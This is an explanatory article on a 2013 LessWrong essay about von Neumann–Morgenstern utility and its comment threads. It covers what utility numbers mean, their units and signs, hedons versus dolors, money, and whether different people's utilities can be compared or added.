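# The LessWrong discussion of nyan_sandwich's "Pinpointing Utility": comparing and adding up utilities

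## What did "Pinpointing Utility" claim?

*Pinpointing Utility* is an essay about what utility numbers mean. A user with the pseudonym nyan_sandwich posted it in early 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision-making. In decision theory, utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The essay concerns the version that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, known as VNM utility. It argues that a VNM utility encodes only how one agent chooses under uncertainty. On this view, the number does not measure how good an outcome feels and can't be meaningfully compared between people.

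"Pinpointing Utility" is the sequel to nyan_sandwich's "Morality is Awesome", posted on 6 January 2013. The earlier post proposed that people judge outcomes by how "awesome" they are, because the word evokes ordinary intuitions and avoids the vocabulary of moral philosophy. It linked to *Fake Utility Functions*, a 2007 essay against the idea that one simple formula could capture everything humans value. The sequel, which was online by 2 April, puts numbers on awesomeness. Its opening question is how awesome it is that a wizard has turned you into a whale, and the answer given is "10.3 Awesomes". The rest of the essay is about what such an answer could mean.

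The comments run longer than the essay. Many are about the size, sign and units of utility numbers. Others are about whether it is possible to add up different people's utilities, and here commenters cited the economists John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen. Some commenters doubted that human preferences obey the VNM axioms. Other threads are about money and about agents who do not know what they prefer.

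### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

At the start of the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. The textbook chapter *Preference* gives the example of a person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. An observer could assign the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 would fit the choices equally well.

Numbers that only show the order of outcomes are useless for evaluating risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order matters, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and make it look better.

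The philosopher Frank Ramsey found the way out in 1926, and von Neumann rediscovered it in a simpler form. An observer can learn more about an agent by watching choices between lotteries, a lottery being a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. The VNM theorem places four conditions, the VNM axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
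2. Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then the agent likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C.
4. Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then the agent also likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

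*Preference* lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which an agent is indifferent between a lottery that has other lotteries as prizes and a simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Reduction as a technical background assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

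EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An agent's utilities are a way of writing down preferences it already has, not the basis for working out what to prefer. An agent that has never heard of utility still has a VNM utility function, as long as its preferences fit the axioms.

In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller likes a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were given 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

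The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does every function u' = au + b with a greater than 0, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, multiplying every utility by a and adding b turns each lottery's expected utility EU into a·EU + b. The order of the lotteries stays the same when a is positive, but a negative a would reverse it.

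Temperature is similar. Ten and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" as the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit.

In an early version of the paragraph on this point, nyan_sandwich complained that talk of scaling and shifting made it sound "as if there were some background quantities" that could move. A commenter replied that mathematicians don't mean this, and that they use "utility function" to mean the whole class of functions related by positive affine transformations, not any one of them. Nyan_sandwich, who did not disagree about the mathematics, thanked the commenter and rewrote the paragraph, which now presents units and zero points as an engineer's preferred way of thinking about what is "basically the same thing".

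### VNM utility and welfare

The word "utility" is older than the theorem, and in its older sense, welfare utility, it refers to a person's happiness or well-being. An earlier LessWrong post, *VNM expected utility theory*, had already warned against confusing welfare utility with VNM utility. According to that post, VNM utility characterizes decisions and was never meant to characterize well-being. The post proposed calling the older concept "welfare"; the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls it experienced utility.

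Altruism shows how much welfare and VNM utility can differ. Suppose a woman gives up a holiday to nurse a sick friend and has a miserable fortnight. She has sacrificed some welfare but no VNM utility, because if she preferred nursing the friend, that option has the higher VNM utility by definition. *VNM expected utility theory* therefore calls the idea that an agent might sacrifice VNM utility for others a contradiction. The two quantities probably rise and fall together for most people most of the time, which may be why they are easy to confuse.

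### Five conditions and a warning

In *Pinpointing Utility* the theorem appears only by way of its result. Nyan_sandwich takes it that most readers find the VNM axioms reasonable, and then gives five conditions that are "necessary and sufficient to be talking about utility":

1. A utility is a single real number.
2. Each outcome has a utility.
3. The utility of a probability distribution over outcomes is its expected utility.
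4. The agent prefers the action that leads to the highest utility.
5. No other operations are defined.

The five conditions restrict what anyone may do with the numbers that the VNM theorem supplies. The essay sometimes calls them "axioms", but they are different from the VNM axioms, which restrict an agent's preferences. For example, "10.3 Awesomes" is a real number assigned to the outcome in which a wizard has turned you into a whale. With no second outcome to average it with and no action to choose, you can't do anything further with it.

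Most of the essay's argument depends on the ban on other operations, which nyan_sandwich explains using the programming term "type error". A type error is an attempt to apply an operation to a kind of thing for which it has no meaning, such as dividing a name by a date. A strict compiler, the program that translates code into a form a machine can run, stops when it detects one. People have no such check, so someone who misuses a utility gets no warning and goes on reasoning with a number that no longer represents any preferences.

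"Pinpointing Utility" also compares utilities to radioactive material. They are safe inside their containment, where one only compares them and takes expectations, but anyone who handles an "unshielded" utility gets radiation poisoning. Unshielded handling includes trying to feel a utility, reading something into its size or sign (which nyan_sandwich calls numerology), and comparing one agent's utilities with another's.

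Taken literally, the ban is a little too strict for the essay itself. Nyan_sandwich later describes a day as a whale as "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day", where a "tasty sandwich" is the difference between a normal day and the same day with a sandwich. This divides one utility difference by another, and division is not among the permitted operations. The division is harmless because the constant b cancels when one utility is subtracted from another, and a cancels when the differences are divided, so the ratio is the same for every utility function that represents the agent. The ratio also describes a choice between lotteries, since it means the agent is indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a normal day with a 1/500 chance of becoming a whale instead. A more exact ban would allow any operation whose result still holds after a positive affine transformation.

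In one of the essay's examples, you are offered a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling your remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of killing you. Let death have a utility of 0 and your remaining lifespan a utility of 1. If every further year adds the same utility, the doubled lifespan has a utility of 2, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and you should accept. If you would refuse, the doubled lifespan has a utility of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the later years add less utility than the earlier ones. For nyan_sandwich, there is no further fact about your utility for years of life that could make that refusal a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

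There might be excellent arguments, unconnected with risk, for valuing each year of life as much as the last. Nyan_sandwich answers that adjusting the utility function because of such arguments is radiation poisoning again. This seems right about VNM utility, unless the arguments also change your mind about the gamble. But they may still be good arguments about welfare, since a person can believe that the sixtieth year of life is as good as the thirtieth and still refuse to bet one against the other.

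### The sandwich, the sun and the whale

All this invites an objection, which nyan_sandwich raises in the essay. If gambles are the only way to define a utility function, and choosing gambles is its only use, the concept looks idle. The reply is that an agent's attitude to some gambles restricts the attitudes it can consistently take to others. Suppose you are indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of being a whale tomorrow. Suppose you are also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. Give a normal rainy day a utility of 0 and a day as a whale a utility of 1. Then:

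u(sandwich) = 1/500

0.3 × u(sun) = 1/500

u(sun) = 1/150

So guaranteed sun should be worth exactly as much to you as a 1/150 chance of the whale day, though you may never have compared the two.

The same result follows from the axioms without using utilities. If you preferred the certain sunny day to the 1/150 chance of the whale, then by independence you would also prefer a 30% chance of the sunny day to a 1/500 chance of the whale (0.3 × 1/150 = 1/500), with a normal day otherwise in both cases. But you like each of those gambles exactly as much as a sandwich, so by transitivity you must be indifferent between them. The opposite preference leads to the same contradiction.

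A sandwich is worth a 1/500 chance of the whale, but two sandwiches need not be worth a 1/250 chance, and neither need a sandwich together with a 30% chance of sun. Utilities belong to whole outcomes (nyan_sandwich calls them "monolithic"), and the parts of an outcome may affect each other's value, for example if you were taught as a child that bread in the sun is bad. A further gamble can test whether sun and sandwiches add up for a particular person. If they do, that person is indifferent between a coin flip for "both or neither" and a coin flip for "only the sun or only the sandwich". Some people's preferences have this kind of independence between parts of an outcome under some conditions, but the independence axiom does not require it.

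Someone who rejects the axioms also need not accept the conclusion. Nyan_sandwich defends the axioms by appealing to a "strong meta-intuition" that preferences ought to be consistent, but grants that this is one intuition among many and that a person might have to give it up if it caused too much trouble.

### "Utility is Personal"

A short section of *Pinpointing Utility* argues that VNM theory doesn't cover interpersonal utility at all. The theory assigns a utility to each outcome, not to each pair of a person and an outcome, so it provides no separate utilities for different people that could be compared. Comparing utilities between agents would require using the raw numbers directly, which the post treats as unsafe.

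Nyan_sandwich writes that we seem to have reason to care what others want, but that this concern belongs "inside the utility function, in moral philosophy", and does not conclude that agents should be selfish. For example, a man might rather see a hungry colleague eat his sandwich than eat it himself. His utility function then gives a higher number to the outcome in which the colleague eats. The colleague's hunger affects that number, and perhaps the colleague's wishes do too, but the colleague's own utility function is not part of the calculation.

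VNM utility describes a single agent's preferences, so nyan_sandwich does not expect it to appear in utilitarian attempts to combine many people's preferences, and would take its appearance there as a sign that someone had confused two different subjects. The essay leaves open what an agent ought to value, and ends by leaving consequentialism, hedonism and utilitarianism "up to you". One commenter objected that merely having a utility function over outcomes seems to make an agent a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. Nyan_sandwich agreed "in some degenerate sense". If an outcome is an entire history of the world, it includes the rules an agent followed, and a utility function can assign higher utility to following them.

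The literature supports nyan_sandwich's narrow point about comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy returns to the three holidays and supposes that two people have exactly the same preferences, down to the 3/4 lottery. For one of them the options might range from a living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range from bad to quite bad. Neither person's choices between lotteries would reveal this difference, so we cannot say that sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok does as much good as the reverse. Nyan_sandwich's advice was "Don't try it", but the encyclopedia concludes only that such comparisons have no meaning "absent further assumptions".

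## What do a utility's size, unit and sign mean?

A utility number is hard to interpret even when only one person is involved. A positive affine transformation of an agent's utilities leaves all of the agent's choices unchanged, so the 10.3 in "10.3 Awesomes" could just as well be −4 or a million. Much of the discussion under *Pinpointing Utility* was about how to describe such a quantity and what meaning its size and sign still have.

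### An equivalence class or a measuring scale?

The commenter who objected to nyan_sandwich's "background quantities" was treating a utility function as an equivalence class, a set whose members all count as the same. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, notes for an MIT course, observes that every positive affine transformation can be reversed by another one. If V = αU + β with α greater than 0, then U = V/α − β/α, and 1/α is also greater than 0. Therefore, no function in the class is the original from which the others derive.

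Nyan_sandwich preferred to picture a line with outcomes at different points along it, "a space I can measure distances in". You get a number by choosing one outcome as the zero and the gap between two outcomes as the unit. The commenter replied that mathematicians use "space" and "distance" in exact senses that don't fit here. Most of the equivalence classes are two-dimensional, because a and b can vary separately, and they have no natural distance. For an agent who wants a coin to land heads, the utilities of heads and tails could be 2 and 1, or 3 and 2. The commenter asked what the distance between those two functions is.

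Nyan_sandwich had meant the distance between two outcomes on one scale, as in "X is 5 tasty sandwiches better than Y", and later called it "displacement" because it can be negative. The two eventually agreed that neither was making a mathematical error and that they were using the same words for different things.

It is easy to check that the two descriptions fit together. Let z be the outcome chosen as zero, let s be an outcome the agent prefers to z, and define

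v(x) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(s) − u(z))

This is a ratio of utility differences, so v is the same whichever function in the class u is. Each choice of z and s therefore picks out exactly one function from the class, the one with v(z) = 0 and v(s) = 1. If heads and tails are the only outcomes, choosing z and s sets the utility of both. Nyan_sandwich would give heads a 1 and tails a 0, which leaves no other utilities to measure.

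Another commenter doubted that a whale day or an orgasm (the essay's alternative to the sandwich) could serve as a unit, since 400 orgasms need not be worth 400 times as much as one. The reply was that the distance from Hawaii to the equator can be a unit of distance, even though Hawaii itself can't. Similarly, the utility gained from one sandwich can be a unit, even if a 501st sandwich would make you ill.

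nyan_sandwich originally told readers to divide one utility difference by another, then added a warning after a commenter pointed out that they should divide by the absolute value of the second difference. Suppose your utilities are 10 for a whale day, 0 for a normal day and −2 for a day with toothache, and your unit is the step from a normal day to the toothache day. Dividing by −2 gives the whale day −5 and the toothache day 1, so the toothache day now ranks highest. Dividing by 2 gives 5 and −1, which keeps the original order. More generally, a plain ratio of differences is the same for you and for someone whose preferences are exactly the reverse of yours, because the minus signs cancel. If you divide by the absolute value, the ratio changes sign when the preferences reverse.

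### A scale from 0 to 1

Sandwiches are an awkward unit of utility when the stakes are high. A commenter on "Morality is Awesome" had written that morality also needs a concept of awfulness, since people in the depths of hell would still have choices to make, even with no good options. Nyan_sandwich built a three-option example from this remark. The first option is a date with Satan, which involves helping to torture souls and being raped. The second is a month as a whale roasting in a lake of fire. The third is a "paperclipper", a hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips, ending a couple of hundred billion lives.

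Nyan_sandwich assigns a utility of 1 to the best option, the date, and 0 to the worst, the paperclipper. The lake of fire then has a utility of about 0.999. This number can be read directly as a probability, because you would be indifferent between the lake of fire and a lottery with a 99.9% chance of the date and a 0.1% chance of the paperclipper.

The essay also gives rough figures for the same options in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. The date is 1 QALY worse than a normal day, the lake of fire 50 worse and the paperclipper 5 trillion worse. If utility were proportional to QALYs, the lake of fire should be at about 0.99999999999. A value of 0.999 would make it about 5 billion QALYs worse than the date. Nyan_sandwich admits that the figures "don't quite match" and suspects scope insensitivity, meaning that people's feelings don't grow in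 proportion to the number of lives at stake. The 0-to-1 scale makes the question easier to ask but wouldn't correct for that.

nyan_sandwich can consistently call the date "clearly" the best option and put the lake of fire only 0.1% below it, though one reader found this strange. "Clearly" describes how sure nyan_sandwich is of the order, while the 0.1% is a fraction of the gap between the date and the loss of a couple of hundred billion lives.

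Another commenter disputed the essay's claim that the scale is dimensionless. A dimensionless number is one whose units have cancelled out, such as the Reynolds number, the essay's model, which engineers use to predict how a fluid will flow, whatever the fluid and the size of the pipe. The commenter said that nyan_sandwich hadn't cancelled the units but was merely "neglecting to write them down", and that expecting special insight from this was numerology. The unwritten unit is the gap between the scale's two end points, here the date and the paperclipper.

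Nyan_sandwich first conceded the point and then had second thoughts. Radians and Reynolds numbers also depend on choices that look arbitrary, such as measuring an angle by the radius of a circle and not by its diameter. Another commenter supplied the repair. Lengths have no natural unit but do have a natural zero, so dividing one length by another is enough to give a pure number. Utilities have neither, and it takes three of them:

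(U1 − U2) / (U1 − U3)

With the paperclipper as U1, the lake of fire as U2 and the date as U3, the ratio is (0 − 0.999)/(0 − 1) = 0.999. Nyan_sandwich replied that this was the intention all along.

The 0.999 is dimensionless, but it depends on all three outcomes, not just the lake of fire. If Satan withdrew the paperclipper, the lake of fire would be the worst option left and its utility would drop to 0. The comparison with the Reynolds number is also stronger than the essay justifies. Engineers have found by experiment that flows with the same Reynolds number behave alike. If two decisions have the same utility ratios, it follows only that the agent ranks the corresponding lotteries in the same way, and nyan_sandwich had not worked through enough problems to know whether anything more could be learned from the ratios.

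### Does the size of a utility matter?

The reader who was puzzled by the word "clearly" had a more serious complaint, which was that there is no reason to rank the other options if the option at 1 is already known to be the best. Nyan_sandwich answered that the numbers matter once there is uncertainty. Suppose a whale day has a utility of 1, a normal day 0 and a day with a sandwich 1/500. You need to calculate an expectation to compare the sandwich with a 1/400 chance of a whale day and otherwise a normal day. The gamble is better because its expected utility is 1/400, which is more than 1/500.

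The reader called this a "fatal contradiction" because the essay warns against looking at the sign or magnitude of a utility, yet its author compared 1/400 with 1/500 by their magnitudes.

Subtracting 10 from every utility shows which magnitudes the comparison uses.

| Option | Utility | Utility minus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whale day | 1 | −9 |
| Normal day | 0 | −10 |
| Day with a sandwich | 0.002 | −9.998 |
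| 1/400 chance of a whale day, otherwise a normal day | 0.0025 | −9.9975 |

The numbers in the second column are all negative and differ from those in the first, but the gamble still beats the sandwich by the same 0.0005. Multiplying all the utilities by 7 would make the margin seven times as large without changing the choice. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the differences between utilities.

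The table also shows why commenters insisted in several replies that "a 1/400 chance of a whale day" is an incomplete description. It leaves out what happens in the other 399 cases out of 400. If those are normal days, leaving them out doesn't change the sum on the first scale, because a normal day has a utility of 0. On the second scale, someone who multiplied only the whale day by 1/400 would get −9/400, or −0.0225. That is higher than −9, so a small chance of being a whale would seem better than certainly being one. The missing outcome can also change the decision. If the other 399 cases brought a day as far below normal as the sandwich day is above it, the gamble's expected utility on the first scale would be 0.0025 − 0.001995 = 0.000505. That is less than the sandwich day's 0.002, so the sandwich would be the better choice.

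The critic answered that 1/400 times the whale's utility is meaningful on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. The other side accepted this, as long as one states that the worst outcome is set at 0. One reply compared the shortcut to cutting corners in a laboratory, which is useful for people who know what they're doing but dangerous for everyone else.

By then the disagreement was mostly about wording. As the defenders said, no calculation in the essay depends on the size of a single utility on its own. But the essay's conclusion does read like a complete ban on using magnitudes, which, as the critic pointed out, would rule out expected utility. The critic also complained that the text kept changing with no sign of what had been edited.

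A strong feeling doesn't indicate a large utility. Some readers said the rape and torture in the hell example upset them, and nyan_sandwich remarked that nobody seemed to mind the paperclipping of the universe, which is far worse. Someone admitted getting angrier about a turtle thrown against a wall than about genocides. The reply was that this person had made the mistake of trying to feel a utility.

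### Utilons, degrees and negative utility

The "utils" in that joke, also called utilons, have no fixed size. "Three utilons better" means something only once you have chosen which gap between two outcomes counts as one utilon, and "an outcome worth three utilons" also requires choosing an outcome to count as zero. A LessWrong post from May 2013, *Terminology suggestion*, argues that the word "utils" makes it easy to miss the need for a zero, because it sounds like metres or grams, an amount that one can add up or double. The post recommends "degrees utility" instead, because people who are used to Celsius and Fahrenheit know that the zero of a temperature scale is arbitrary.

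A commenter on "Pinpointing Utility" objected that adding utilities is routine, and that every expected utility is a sum. The proposal's author replied with an example. If u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 2, then three times A's utility is more than B's. Subtracting 2 from both changes none of the agent's preferences, but the utilities become −1 and 0, and three times A's utility is now less than B's. So "three times A's utility" can't refer to anything in the agent's preferences. Expected utility doesn't have this problem because its weights add up to 1.

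The protester ended up arguing that people who add utilities usually mean differences, such as how much better it is to have a banana than not. The author granted that differences can be added. Clock times work the same way, since you can add two durations but not 3 o'clock and 4 o'clock.

Others disliked "degrees utility" because it was clumsy or departed from academic usage. Their alternatives included "degrees VNM" and "50+C utils", where the C refers to the unknown constant added to an integral in calculus. "Util" has also acquired a looser sense. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, *Terminology review* uses it for large-scale impact, as opposed to a "fuzzy", which may help one person a little and makes the helper feel good. This kind of util is closer to welfare utility than to VNM utility.

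A negative utility means only that an outcome is worse than the one set to zero. If the whale day is zero, the essay's normal day has a utility of −400 orgasms. Nyan_sandwich imagines a reader objecting that this would mean "experiencing huge disutility" on every ordinary day, and answers that nobody experiences a VNM utility. The hell example uses no negative utilities. Nyan_sandwich concludes that awesomeness is enough, with no need for awfulness, because choosing among the horrors of hell has the same structure as choosing between a BLT, a turkey club and a handful of dirt for lunch.

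Strictly, the structure is the same only if the turkey club is 0.999 of the way from the dirt to the BLT. And the choice in hell still seems more important. Nyan_sandwich explains this by saying that people have limited money, energy and attention for all their decisions, so it makes sense to give more to some than to others. Comparing the two decisions in this way requires putting both on one scale, which can't be done with two separate 0-to-1 scales.

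### Hedons and dolors

The difference between pleasure and pain is harder to explain as a choice of where to put the zero. One commenter asked why there should be positive and negative units of feeling, hedons and dolors, when the distinction makes no sense in decision theory. They also wondered whether anyone had designed a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, with something like pleasure and pain, since that might show why the two feelings evolved.

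One commenter answered that there may be no neat purpose. Humans have many systems for different kinds of good and bad feeling, and grief uses different circuits from physical pain. We construct a common unit afterwards by asking people about gambles, such as whether they would rather risk losing their husband or risk having an elephant jump on their leg for ten minutes. People answer these questions inconsistently, so the unit is at best an idealization. Another commenter suggested that a living thing's normal state is to be alive and able to reproduce, and that pain warns of falling below it.

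On learning agents, a proposal came two years later. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identify happiness with the temporal difference error, which is the gap between how well things turn out at one step and how well the agent expected them to. In its standard form the error is

r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the agent's estimate of the rewards to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An agent that expected 10 and got 7 has a happiness of −3, even though 7 is better than nothing.

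The zero of this error is not arbitrary. If you add a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, each correct estimate V rises by c/(1 − γ), so the error changes by c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ), which is 0. Happiness in this sense therefore has a meaningful sign, but the sign shows whether things went better than expected, not whether to choose the outcome. Happiness in this sense is also a single number, so it doesn't explain why people seem to have two.

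Other commenters took the two quantities as given and tried to rank combinations of them. If (h, d) is an experience with h hedons and d dolors, then (1, 0) is clearly better than (0, 1), but it is not clear how (1, 1) compares with (0, 0). Subtracting dolors from hedons makes the last two equal, but this assumes that one hedon exactly cancels one dolor, which is the point in question.

A commenter next suggested ranking the pairs by their distance from the origin, √(h² + d²). This ranks (2, 0), pure pleasure, equal to (0, 2), pure pain. The commenter admitted to having pictured two quantities that one wants to maximize, and proposed the ratio h/d instead. Then (0.002, 0.00001) has a ratio of 200 and (10, 1) has a ratio of 10, so a barely noticeable experience comes out twenty times better than a very pleasant one with a little pain, which another commenter wrote "would be surprising".

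The thread ended up with an exchange rate, for example one hedon for 3.67 dolors. At that rate (1, 1) is better than (0, 0), because the hedon more than offsets the dolor. A fixed rate would also make the second dimension redundant, since one could redefine the dolor to be worth one hedon and subtract dolors from hedons. But one commenter imagined a rate that varies, where h hedons might offset d dolors when h⁴ = d⁵. One hedon would then offset one dolor, but it would take 32 hedons to offset 16 dolors, so severe pain would take more pleasure per dolor to offset than mild pain.

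An agent can have transitive preferences without an exchange rate between hedons and dolors, contrary to what the commenter who proposed the rate thought. It could always choose the option with the lowest expected number of dolors and use hedons only to break ties. Its preferences would be complete and transitive, but they would violate the continuity axiom, because no number of hedons would make up for even the smallest added chance of a dolor.

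The idea of two dimensions reappeared in 2018 in *A Simple Two-Axis Model of Subjective States*, by the LessWrong user moridinamael. In its main example, a friend is briefly in town while you have a headache. The joy of the conversation and the pain of the headache don't cancel out, so a single total would hide what the afternoon was like. Critics replied that the point of utility is to choose, and that two numbers can't settle whether to get out of bed. Both claims can be true, because joy and suffering may vary separately as feelings, while your decision to see the friend shows how you weigh that much joy against that much suffering.

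### Is money a kind of utility?

A final thread began with the claim that money is "society's main representation of utility". Nyan_sandwich replied that money can be evidence of what people prefer but is not a representation of utility. The claim's defender pointed to companies, which try to maximize the value of their shares. The defender also compared hyperinflation to wireheading. Wireheading means stimulating a reward signal directly without achieving what it is supposed to track, much as printing banknotes increases the amount of money without making anyone richer.

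An opponent thought this comparison showed the opposite, because wireheading produces a lot of happiness but little utility for most plausible utility functions, and because it would be absurd to say that a government can print as much utility as it likes. Another reply was that, by definition, an agent can't be risk-averse about utility, because its utilities already include its attitude to risk, but most people are risk-averse about money. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $1,100 or losing $1,000 gives up an expected $50, but isn't necessarily making a mistake. The defender answered that a representation of utility doesn't have to be proportional to it. But then the money has to be converted into utility before anyone can calculate expected utility, and the conversion depends on the person's preferences about gambles.

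One participant brought up *Money*, an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which suggests a more limited connection. A roughly rational agent moves dollars from one use to another whenever that raises its expected utility. Once no such move is left, the last dollar it spends on each thing adds the same expected utility. A dollar can then serve as a unit of utility for small changes in that agent's life, but not for sums large enough to change how much expected utility another dollar would add.

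## Can the utilities of different people be compared or added?

Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing between a concert and a film for an evening out together. Ann's VNM utilities are 1 for the concert and 0 for the film, and Bob's are 0 for the concert and 0.6 for the film. The totals are 1 for the concert and 0.6 for the film, so the concert seems better overall. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 10, they still describe the same preferences, because this is a positive affine transformation, and he would make the same choices in every situation. But the film's total is now 6 and the concert's is still 1, so the film seems better overall.

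This trouble comes only from the choice of unit. Adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities would raise both totals by 100 and leave the concert ahead. Adding Ann's and Bob's utilities requires an exchange rate between a unit of hers and a unit of his, and their choices don't provide one.

### The 0-to-1 rule

An obvious remedy is normalization, which fixes the zero and the unit of each person's utility function. Nyan_sandwich's scale for the choices in hell gives 0 to the worst option and 1 to the best. Relative utilitarianism, as economists call it, scales each person's utilities this way and then adds them. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 10 no longer changes the total, because normalization cancels the multiplication.

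With only X and Y to choose from, Bob's 0.6 becomes 1 and the two outcomes tie. Any two options would tie if two people disagreed about them, even if one person hardly cared. Then a friend offers a boat trip (Z), with a utility of 0.5 for Ann and 6 for Bob on their original scales.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Bob after normalization | Normalized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (concert) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
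| Y (film) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Z (boat trip) | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

The boat trip now ranks first, and the concert now ranks above the film, even though nobody has changed their mind about the concert or the film. If the boat trip is then cancelled, the choice between the concert and the film depends on whether the boat trip stays in the calculation.

Even an outcome that nobody wants can have this effect. Suppose the boat trip is replaced by a karaoke night, which Ann likes exactly as much as the film and which has a utility of −5.4 for Bob. Bob's scale now runs from −5.4 to 0.6, which puts the concert at 0.9 and the film at 1 for him. The concert has the higher total, 1.9 to 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who made it in 1951.

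The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave an argument for the rule in 1995. If utility measures only how far people get what they prefer, two people who each get the outcome at the top of their own ranking are both doing as well as they can. Giving them different numbers would be arbitrary, and the same is true of two people at the bottom. This argument concerns a person's whole ranking, not the options for one evening, so a cancelled boat trip wouldn't matter. But it requires everyone to have a best and a worst outcome, or at least limits that their utilities never pass. The rule also gives the same range to someone who cares intensely about everything and to someone who cares about very little, but Hausman took this as a reason to deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

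*All of conchis's Comments + Replies*, an archive of one LessWrong user's remarks, includes a later exchange on the same idea. Chantiel proposed measuring life satisfaction on a scale from 0, for the worst situation a person could be in, to 1, for the best. Conchis saw the appeal of making people comparable in this way, but thought the proposal seemed to rescale some underlying satisfaction rather than define it. Chantiel argued that without limits, a "utility monster", a being whose satisfaction can rise or fall enormously, would outweigh everyone else.

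Normalizing also has the practical benefit of limiting exaggeration. If a committee adds up reported utilities without normalizing them, Bob can get the film just by reporting bigger numbers. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) lists preventing this among the reasons to normalize. People can still misreport their middle options, however. If Ann claims that the boat trip is as bad for her as the film, the boat trip's total falls from 1.5 to 1, and it only ties with the concert.

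Another approach is to look for a common unit outside the utilities. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable when they share such a unit. In their simplest example, t more units of some good always add t to anyone's utility, so a utility difference of t is worth t units of the good to everyone. Suppose the good is money, Ann would pay £10 to have the concert instead of the film, and Bob would pay £30 for the reverse. Adding their utilities then favours the film by £20.

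Caradonna and Raines extend the idea from goods to any change in the state of society that raises everyone's utility by the same number. For people whose preferences obey the VNM axioms, they find that a plain sum of VNM utilities, the 0-to-1 rule and a rule named after John Nash, which multiplies people's utilities together (the same as adding their logarithms), differ only in the choice of unit. The choice of unit can change how outcomes are ranked, and it takes a further economic or moral judgement. They don't claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels. If Bob is rich and would hardly notice losing £30, money is still a common unit, but it may not be a fair one.

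### Sen's partial comparisons

A commenter on *Pinpointing Utility* cited the economist Amartya Sen's 1998 Nobel lecture, which argued that social choice theory, the study of how to get from individual preferences to collective decisions, needs some interpersonal comparisons, though they needn't be unlimited. The commenter thought these comparisons would need restrictions like the ones nyan_sandwich had placed on a single person's utilities.

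In the example of the evening out, a rough comparison can be enough. If one unit of Bob's original scale counts for w units of Ann's, the film beats the concert only when 0.6w is greater than 1, or w is above 5/3. Someone who is sure that w lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can therefore recommend the concert.

Nyan_sandwich replied that interpersonal utility is "a different beast" and that utilitarians need "a new thing built from the ground up", and would be very surprised if this new thing turned out to be VNM utility. This doesn't contradict Sen, who claimed that comparisons are necessary but didn't claim that choices between lotteries provide them.

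### The argument in "Phil's post"

The longest thread on the subject began when conchis asked whether nyan_sandwich knew of a debate between Sen and the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi had used the VNM axioms to argue for utilitarianism, and Sen had reached a conclusion close to nyan_sandwich's. Conchis then worried that it had been unfair to Harsanyi to associate his argument with "Phil's post", which was much less sophisticated.

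The post was *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, which PhilGoetz had published on LessWrong in 2009. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average utility of the people in them. PhilGoetz observed that an expected-utility maximizer doesn't care how utility is spread over its possible futures, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good as a certain 5. An average utilitarian is likewise indifferent to how utility is spread over people. PhilGoetz argued that if the VNM axioms are right for one person's possible futures, they are probably right for a population too, with people in place of possible futures. In that case, either average utilitarianism is correct or rationality isn't the maximization of expected utility.

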